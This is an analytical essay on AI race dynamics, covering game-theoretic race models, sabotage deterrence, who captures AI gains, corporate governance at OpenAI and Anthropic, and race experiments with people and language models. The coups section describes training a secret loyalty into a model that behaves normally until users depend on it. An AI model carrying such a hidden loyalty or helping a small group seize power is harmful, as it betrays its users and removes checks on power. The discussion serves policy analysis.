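The race between Fudenberg and Koh's companies never ends, so a cheat can always be punished later. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies races that do end. Developers have to complete a number of steps, with a small benefit for each and a large prize for the last. Ignoring safety saves money and makes a developer faster by a factor *s*, but a developer that always ignores it suffers a disaster with probability *p*. One that ignores it half the time runs half that risk.

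Han and colleagues compare three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safely and then copies its rival's previous move. They simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing better and occasionally try a different strategy.

In a short race, copying the rival doesn't help, because a conditionally safe developer who meets a reckless one is careful in the first round, and that alone is enough to lose the prize. With 100 steps and a prize of 10,000, the prize is worth 100 per step, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4. If the disaster risk *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, developers would be better off if all were safe, but safe strategies win out only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, recklessness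 spreads although it leaves the developers worse off. At a disaster risk of 75%, the reckless strategy made up 81% of the population in the long run, while at 90% it disappeared. With more than two developers in each race, recklessness spreads over a wider range of risks.

In a race of a million steps, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so the ordinary benefits matter far more. In two examples with a disaster risk of 75%, the reckless strategy's share fell to 13% and 20%. Copying the rival did better than unconditional safety when unsafe work was hard to detect and worse when it was easy.

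Below the 33% threshold, Han and colleagues consider it better to let developers ignore safety, and they warn against over-regulation. But they count only the developers' payoffs, and a 30% chance of disaster may be terrible for everyone else even when it is a good bet for a developer.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion about timing in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In their model, two countries choose in each round between a steady and an accelerated path, and AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Suppose that accelerating would be worth 15 points to a country, after allowing for the extra danger, if AGI arrived in this round. If the chance of that is 10%, restraint can last if the country gains at least about 1.7 points more per round from ordinary AI on the steady path.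 If the chance is 50%, it has to gain at least 15 points more. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder, even if the belief is wrong. Han and colleagues warn that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce safety precautions.

### Leaders and laggards

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a laboratory game responded to their opponent's previous move and chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe had studied the effect of being behind in theory, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. A state has a reason to wait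 because, once it has learned enough, it can use the technology without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states, and a disaster is worth −1 to both.

In a simplified case, a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is the laggard's enmity, then deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6*e*. That is better than waiting if enmity is above 0.25. If the chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, enmity would have to be above about 0.67. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it hates to lose and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. Stafford and his colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is not far behind but can win only by cutting corners.

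If such a laggard catches up, the danger falls, because it can now get the same performance from a technology it understands better and has a fair chance of winning safely if it waits. With low enmity or a weak laggard, catching up raises the danger, because the laggard would not have gambled while behind and now has a reason to compete. The common belief that the closest races are the most dangerous is therefore true only under some conditions. In the one-off model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams had nothing to gain by waiting, a small lead was always more dangerous than a large one if the teams knew each other's capabilities.

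Safer technology can also increase the danger. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if a single use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would start using a technology they had been afraid to use. If enmity is high, the states may be using it already, and then safety research reduces the danger. Lower enmity never makes a disaster more likely in this model. Stafford and his colleagues prefer reducing enmity over helping one side catch up or pull ahead, which is riskier.

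### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who say nobody can risk stopping usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Abraham and colleagues give an exact condition for it in the one-round version of their model. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both take the steady path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both expect to lose *c* from the added danger. A country that accelerates while its rival stays steady therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

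With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 20. The case for a prisoner's dilemma is strongest if coming second would be a calamity. Tan expects the first country to reach AGI to become so dominant that its rival would in effect lose its sovereignty. If that puts *B* at −100, the gain rises to 50. A government that thinks AI is dangerous would still have reason to accelerate for such a gain if it thought its own acceleration added little to the danger. It may also doubt that it would notice in time if its rival cheated, and the calculations about secrecy show that this doubt alone can be enough to end restraint.

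The case on the other side is that a disaster would be far worse than losing. Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma for this reason. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and they get four possible situations:

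- If states think a catastrophe would be bearable, and especially if they are nearly level, both race. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- If they fear a catastrophe more, both prefer a joint pause, but each is afraid of being the only one to pause.
- If one is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.
- If they fear a catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the other does.

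Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. They accept that there is little room for a moratorium now, but argue that there will be more as fear of losing control of AI grows. Much of their evidence for this comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are only an indirect guide to what governments would do.

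Whether a state should race while its rival holds back depends heavily on the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose that victory is worth 1, a world in which nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If the risk is 15%, a state that races alone can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is worse than holding back too if a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If the risk is 5%, the catastrophe has to be more than 19 times as bad.

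The two sides also tend to have different kinds of restraint in mind. Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody will build AGI even if both countries take the steady path, so fear of losing the race remains a reason to accelerate. Under a complete halt, nobody loses as long as both countries comply, and a state would break the halt only to win. With the same *x* of 0.25, a fearful state that values victory at just 10 and defeat at −100 gains 27.5 by breaking a slowdown and only 10 by breaking a halt, before counting the danger. An ambitious state that values victory at 100 and defeat at 20 gains 20 by breaking a slowdown and 100 by breaking a halt. So a halt may suit rivals who mostly fear each other, while a slowdown may be easier to keep between rivals who each want to win.

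Even if the race is a stag hunt, two suspicious governments would probably both end up racing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also hold each other back with threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. The possible attacks range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical strikes. *Against racing to AGI* notes that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend physical strikes only as a last resort.

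The threat of sabotage works by changing the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual care might be worth 3 to each side and rushing alone worth 4. If the rival has a probability *q* of noticing and wrecking the project, leaving it worth nothing, the expected value of rushing alone falls to 4(1 − *q*). That is less than 3 when *q* is above one quarter, so even unreliable sabotage could deter rushing.

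Carrying out the threat also has to be in the rival's interest. Suppose that losing the race is worth 0 to the rival, stopping the project is worth 1, and a war is worth −10. Attacking then makes sense only if the chance that it leads to war is below one in eleven. Hacking a data centre might meet that condition, but bombing one in a nuclear-armed country might not.

Critics doubt that states could know when to attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, discusses an earlier proposal to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. That proposal assumed that other countries could detect and stop progress at some level, and that stopping it there would prevent AI from becoming smarter than people. MAIM depends on a similar assumption. If a project could go from an ordinary model to a decisive one within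 weeks, or could do so on hidden computers, the warning would come too late. Secret progress therefore undermines deterrence much as it undermines pacing.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* recalls that Cold War early-warning systems repeatedly reported nuclear attacks that had not happened. A dangerous AI project could be even harder to recognise, because it may look like any other AI research. Deterrence therefore works only if rivals have a similar idea of which projects would provoke an attack. According to *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, the threats would not settle into an equilibrium, and the uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), gives some support to this worry. In Root's basic model of the United States and China, cooperation brings the most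 growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Repeating the game or allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments can only choose how stable to make the resulting stand-off.

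*Against racing to AGI* takes a more favourable view of deterrence than these critics, because deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But it warns that better surveillance and stronger defences, both products of AI progress, could make covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only the threat of a missile attack, which a rival would find harder to believe because an attack would be far more likely to start a war.

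## Who gets the gains from AI

Sabotaging a rival's AI project makes sense only if the winner would gain a great deal and could keep it. Most of the models above assume such gains. How far the people who control AI can exclude others determines how large the gains would be and whether they would go to a company, a government or the public.

### How the gains could stay with the owners

A company that trains a model can sell it to anyone, sell it to chosen customers, or keep it for its own staff. Forgoing sales makes commercial sense only if private use is worth more, for example in building the next model before rivals can. But a company with bills as large as Anthropic's has to sell something valuable soon. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing shows $417 billion in future leases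 for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. However, Mowshowitz also takes the core of the business plan to be recursive self-improvement, which is the private use most likely to be worth more than sales.

AI can also remove a check on power. Owners have needed workers, and rulers have needed officials and soldiers, all of whom can strike, leak or refuse an order. If AI does their work, they lose that leverage, even if the AI is cheap and anyone can buy it. Competition between AI companies therefore does little to preserve this check.

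Early gains can lead to later ones, because profits buy more chips and good models help to build better ones. But a company's relative lead widens only if it grows faster than its rivals. If one company is twice the size of another and both grow by 40% a year, it stays twice the size. If the larger company grows by 50% a year and the smaller by 30%, the larger is about four times the size after five years. Recursive self-improvement could produce such a difference in growth rates if a company's best model speeds up that company's research and nobody else's. Copying helps followers catch up, since they can often reach a given level of capability more cheaply than the company that got there first.

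### Coups with few accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which AI replaces the people needed to carry out a coup. A coup normally needs many helpers, and any of them may back out. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

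This safeguard depends heavily on the number of people involved. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 50 people and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The plot would stay secret about 8% of the time. If AI cut the number to five, it would stay secret about 77% of the time.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power without needing many human helpers. The head of a government, army or company could replace staff, who owe some loyalty to the law, with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until its users depended on it. Those users might include armed forces, some of which already use AI to help choose targets. A few people might also have exclusive access to the best AI systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion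 and strategy. An executive could legally get this access by deciding who may use an unreleased model.

The value of having sole use of an AI system depends on how fast AI improves, which Davidson also studies (Filan, 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). If one developer pulls far ahead within months, its private systems may have no equal, but anyone plotting a coup while several developers are level would face rivals with similar tools.

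The proposed remedies include training models to refuse to help with a coup, letting outsiders examine models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. If models were trained to refuse, AI could add a check on power as well as remove one. But copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply, whereas human officials decide separately, so a great deal would depend on how a few people had trained the model.

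### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect a similar outcome even if no one plots it. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to provide schools, roads and fair courts, because these raise what people earn. A government funded by oil has much less reason to do so, and economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do nearly any job to put every state in the same position, and they expect companies to lose their reason to pay and train people too.

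Oil states differ greatly, however. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its citizens live well. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that the outcomes differed because rulers want above all to stay in power, and spend according to the threats they see to their rule.

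If that is right, the intelligence curse depends partly on the problem that Davidson and his co-authors describe. People who can vote a government out, or bring a country to a halt, can demand a share of what AI produces even if nobody needs their labour. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly do no paid work, yet governments pay them large sums, partly because they vote. If AI also replaced the police and the army, a government could ignore the public much more easily.

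Drago and Laine consider the objection that some jobs, such as teaching, will always go to people. They reply that parents may well want human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers will have no incentive to fund the schools. Their reply is more convincing for an autocracy than for a country where parents vote.

Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse was taking hold if rich states came to depend on taxing AI companies to anything like the extent that Saudi Arabia depends on oil, which supplies about 75% of its government revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

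### Amodei's warning about his own industry

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made both arguments in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei wrote that needing people to carry out their orders has limited autocrats, and that democracy rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. His list of those who might misuse AI to gain power starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and then AI companies.

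Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei called it "somewhat awkward" to name his own industry in his warning. He named it because AI companies control large data centres, train the best models, know most about using them, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He wrote that they could use their products to "brainwash" those users. Mowshowitz finds it curious that the companies come only fourth on Amodei's list. Amodei had little to gain by naming them, which makes the warning more credible, but a list headed by China also suits an American company that wants to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

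Amodei also fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026). He and Anthropic's other six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though an owner can give away a fortune and still make all the decisions. Mowshowitz replies that people will lose their leverage once the economy stops needing them, however the wealth is distributed.

### What innovators have usually kept

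The economic record gives much less reason to expect AI developers to keep most of the gains. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) used data on productivity and profits to estimate that businesses that introduced new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2.2% of its value. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

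The 2.2% figure comes from two estimates: innovators at first received about 7% of the value of an innovation, and competition then reduced that share by about 20% a year. If the benefit to society lasts indefinitely and future gains count for 9% less each year, innovators receive 7% × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20), or 2.2%, of the total. AI owners would keep more if they started with a larger share or lost it more slowly. By the same formula, an owner that began with half the value, and whose share shrank by only 5% a year, would keep 32%.

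Nordhaus's result is an average over a whole economy, and some innovators did far better. So far, AI companies' share of the gains looks fairly ordinary. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson report asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which comes to about $97 billion over 2024 for 82 million users. The leading AI companies took in about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year. Even if all of that had been profit, they would have kept about 7% of the combined value to users and companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the yearly value to American users at $172 billion by early 2026.

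People often ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so these estimates may be too high. They also leave out anyone who lost work because of AI.

The price of using AI models has fallen quickly. According to the 2025 edition of the Stanford report, a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022. By October 2024, a model that did equally well on a standard test of knowledge cost 7 cents for the same amount. The newest models cost much more, but their makers can't charge a high price for the same quality for long.

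Rivals also catch up fast. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Customers who dislike a company's prices or rules can therefore switch to a slightly less advanced open-weight model that no company can take away from them. They still need computers to run it on, so falling model prices may shift some of the gains to the owners of chips and data centres.

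### Why AI could be different

Most of the consumers in Nordhaus's study were also workers or lived with one. If AI halves the price of everything a household buys but cuts its income by 80%, the household can afford only 40% of what it could before, however little the AI companies keep. Open-weight models don't solve this problem, because an accountant replaced by a free model is no better off than one replaced by an expensive model.

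The intelligence curse is a prediction about AI that can do nearly all jobs. As long as people do some necessary tasks better than AI, automating the other tasks can raise demand for people's work, as automation often has in the past. Whether Nordhaus's evidence or the intelligence curse is the better guide therefore depends largely on whether such tasks will remain, which data from 1948 to 2001 can't show.

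Consumers also gain only from what companies sell. The estimates of user benefits and of the open-weight lag cover only models the public can use, so they leave out any model a company keeps to itself. A three-month delay hardly matters to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it could matter enormously if the leader spent those months using a private model to build two more generations. Open-weight models will stay close only as long as someone keeps publishing them, and at present the publishers are mainly a few Chinese companies.

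Low prices don't give customers any power over AI. A firm could pass 98% of the value of its models on to its customers and still decide what those models refuse to do, whom they serve, and whose instructions they put first.

### OpenAI's profit cap and the windfall clause

If one company's profits became enormous, its ownership structure would determine who received them. OpenAI planned for this early. In its 2018 charter, it promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

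In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's board. Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

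Suppose an early stake of $1 million grows to $300 million. Under the cap, the investor would have kept $100 million and the non-profit would have received $200 million. Now the investor keeps it all. If OpenAI is only moderately successful, the non-profit may do better under the new arrangement, because under the old one it had to wait until investors had reached their limits. It loses most if OpenAI comes to dominate the world economy, which is the situation OpenAI designed the cap for. Nearly every further dollar would then have gone to the non-profit under the cap. Now it would get roughly a quarter, plus whatever the extra shares brought.

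While OpenAI was still discussing whether to remove its cap on investors' returns, Drago and Laine saw the proposal as a sign that AI companies were becoming the new rentiers, who live by charging everyone else for access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2025 that a cap made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. Competition may keep profits ordinary, but then a limit of 100 times the investment would hardly ever have cost investors money. Later investors had lower limits, which could have cost them money much sooner, so their objections to the cap don't prove that they expected OpenAI to dominate.

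*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that any AI company could commit in advance to give away a large part of its profits if they ever reached an extraordinary size, measured as a share of world output. For example, a company could promise half of all profits above 1% of world output. With output at $120 trillion, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion a year, several times what any company has ever earned. A company that made $2 trillion in profit would owe $400 billion.

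The best argument for asking companies to make such a promise early is that it costs them little while the windfall is unlikely. Enforcing it later would be hard, because a company with trillions of dollars would have strong reasons to move its profits elsewhere or contest the terms. In the 2021 model of a windfall clause mentioned earlier, firms benefited from joining in a wide range of situations, and joined more often when competition was more dangerous. The model assumed that firms cared about avoiding a disaster as well as about winning. The pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders resemble a windfall clause, but they bind the co-founders personally and not the company.

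### Money and votes at Anthropic

The share structure in Anthropic's filing separates the right to profits from voting control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only Class A. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to profits. Class A holders share the other 49.9%, and Anthropic warns them in the filing that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

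The founders' control of Anthropic hardly depends on their wealth. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. The founders therefore own about 10% of the company. If they gave away 80% of their shares, they would still hold a majority of the votes while owning about 2% of the company.

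The main counterweight is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share of another class and uses it to elect most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, so that they can balance the public's interests against those of stockholders. Under the original terms, set out in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust chose one of five directors and was later to choose three. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

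It is less clear how independent the trust would be in a serious dispute. In June, Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* on a Harvard Law paper which argued that investors could override the company's mission. Under the October terms, outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He adds that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

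The founders' power has limits. If most of them can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Their share also expires once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share doesn't expire, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave.

This structure would make it easier for Anthropic to give up profit for the public good, because investors couldn't remove the people who decided to do so. It would also be hard for outsiders to stop those people if they chose badly. Shareholders, staff, charities, and partners such as Amazon and Google may all share the money while a very small group keeps control of the technology.

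### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already shown how much such control can matter. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and declined to release it publicly. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their systems first. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

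Caution was easy to justify, because attackers could have used the same model, and when the makers of an operating system or a browser fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. The danger was also at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The restriction didn't last long, as on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

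The same facts are also consistent with privileged access. Some of the richest companies in the world, including Amazon and Google, which are large investors in Anthropic, got the model two months before their smaller competitors. A bank outside the programme had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software it used. Anthropic chose the recipients itself, and it got good publicity from announcing a model too dangerous to sell. Critics of a joint slowdown similarly suspect that it would protect the companies already in front.

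What happened to the flaws is better evidence than guesses about motives. If the head start mainly served the public, it should have led to repairs in software that everyone uses. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. A company that wanted to keep the advantage for itself and its partners would not report flaws to maintainers. But most of the benefit to the public had yet to arrive, and by October open-weight models were only six or seven months behind in cybersecurity.

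## Controlled experiments with people and AI agents

Nobody can tell how long Anthropic would have held back Claude Mythos Preview without rivals, because it made the decision only once and under several pressures. But experimenters can run the same decision hundreds of times. Their results so far are mostly about racing, and none of the experiments below measures who ends up with the gains from AI.

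### People racing in pairs

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) describes an online game that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran with paid volunteers. Han also worked on the evolutionary race models described earlier. Each participant ran an imaginary company competing with one other participant's. In every round, both chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. They then saw each other's choices.

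Choosing Unsafe also earned a company more points in every round. If both companies chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, it earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

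Only a company that won or tied for first risked a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. A company that lost kept its points however often it had chosen Unsafe. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk.

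The formulas in the paper give these average scores for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, there is no dilemma, because Unsafe is better whatever the rival does and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the choice between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe is a stag hunt, though at 90% Unsafe beats Safe against an Unsafe rival by less than two points. Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe round is enough to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60% and nine rounds, that carries a risk of less than 7%.

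The experiment signed up 471 people, and the main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. At the 90% level, a winner who chose Unsafe that often had a 51% chance of losing everything.

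The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their first model predicted. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a difference that was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the three groups played on different dates, so participants were not randomly assigned to a risk level. South Africans also made up 69% of the 10% group and only 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant after the analysis adjusted for nationality and other personal details.

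With both predictions unsupported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. Among people who had last chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (a coefficient of about 0.6). An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe into a 65% chance. The effect was weaker in the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. There the coefficient was 0.28 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

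The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the participant's first-round choice. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern was slightly reversed. Averaged over all situations, people who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than people who were ahead.

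These averages may hide a real effect, though. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so players who prefer Unsafe tend to take the lead, which makes leaders look more reckless than their position alone would make them. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen participants a head start.

The design limits what the study can show about AI companies. Every participant had a rival, so there is no group of people working alone to compare them with. Unsafe also paid better in every round, so someone who took a large risk may have done so for the higher pay rather than because of the competition. The study therefore shows how people behave in a race, but not how much of their risk-taking the race caused.

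Each company's risk of a setback also depended only on its own choices. A company that always chose Safe could never suffer one, and the most it could lose to a reckless rival was a fraction of a point in each round and the prize at the end. In the formal models of racing at a loss, by contrast, a disaster hits a company whether or not it takes part, so holding back offers little protection. The experiment therefore does not test how people behave when they share the risk of a catastrophe. Sharing it might make them more careful, because their choices could harm more people, or less careful, because being careful would no longer keep them safe.

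If people do copy their rivals, restraint could spread the same way. But the participants could see every move immediately and knew for certain which moves were unsafe. Companies that keep their best models in-house don't have that information about each other.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). Each model played against copies of itself, and the researchers compared the models with the people in the earlier study. The last column shows what best predicted a player's next choice.

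| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Being ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | The rival's last move |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% | The maximum risk for two, the rival's last move for the third |

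GPT-5.4-nano was almost exactly as reckless as the average person, but it did not respond to its rival as people did. People also differed from each other much more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, and people's races fell into all eleven. Claude Opus 5's races fell into only two, both of which began with each side choosing Safe.

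Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. According to the scores in the first table, this gives the better joint outcome in each case, with 61 points instead of 59 at 10% and 59 instead of 7 at 90%. People did much worse at 90%. However, a model playing its own copy has a rival that probably reasons the same way, so it reaches the good equilibrium of a stag hunt more easily than two strangers would. The result doesn't show that Claude would stay careful against a Gemini model that was racing ahead.

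Instructions strongly affected how the AI agents played. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a sentence to the prompt about the executive in charge of the company, in six versions, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious version to the most risk-tolerant raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. If companies leave competitive decisions to AI agents, the agents' conduct may depend heavily on what their owners ask for, and an agent that is careful by default would then be little protection against an owner who wants to win.

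It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. It never chose Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when the same game came with a different story. The seven models in the main comparison did not take the comprehension test, so a low rate of Unsafe play could reflect caution or confusion.

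Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

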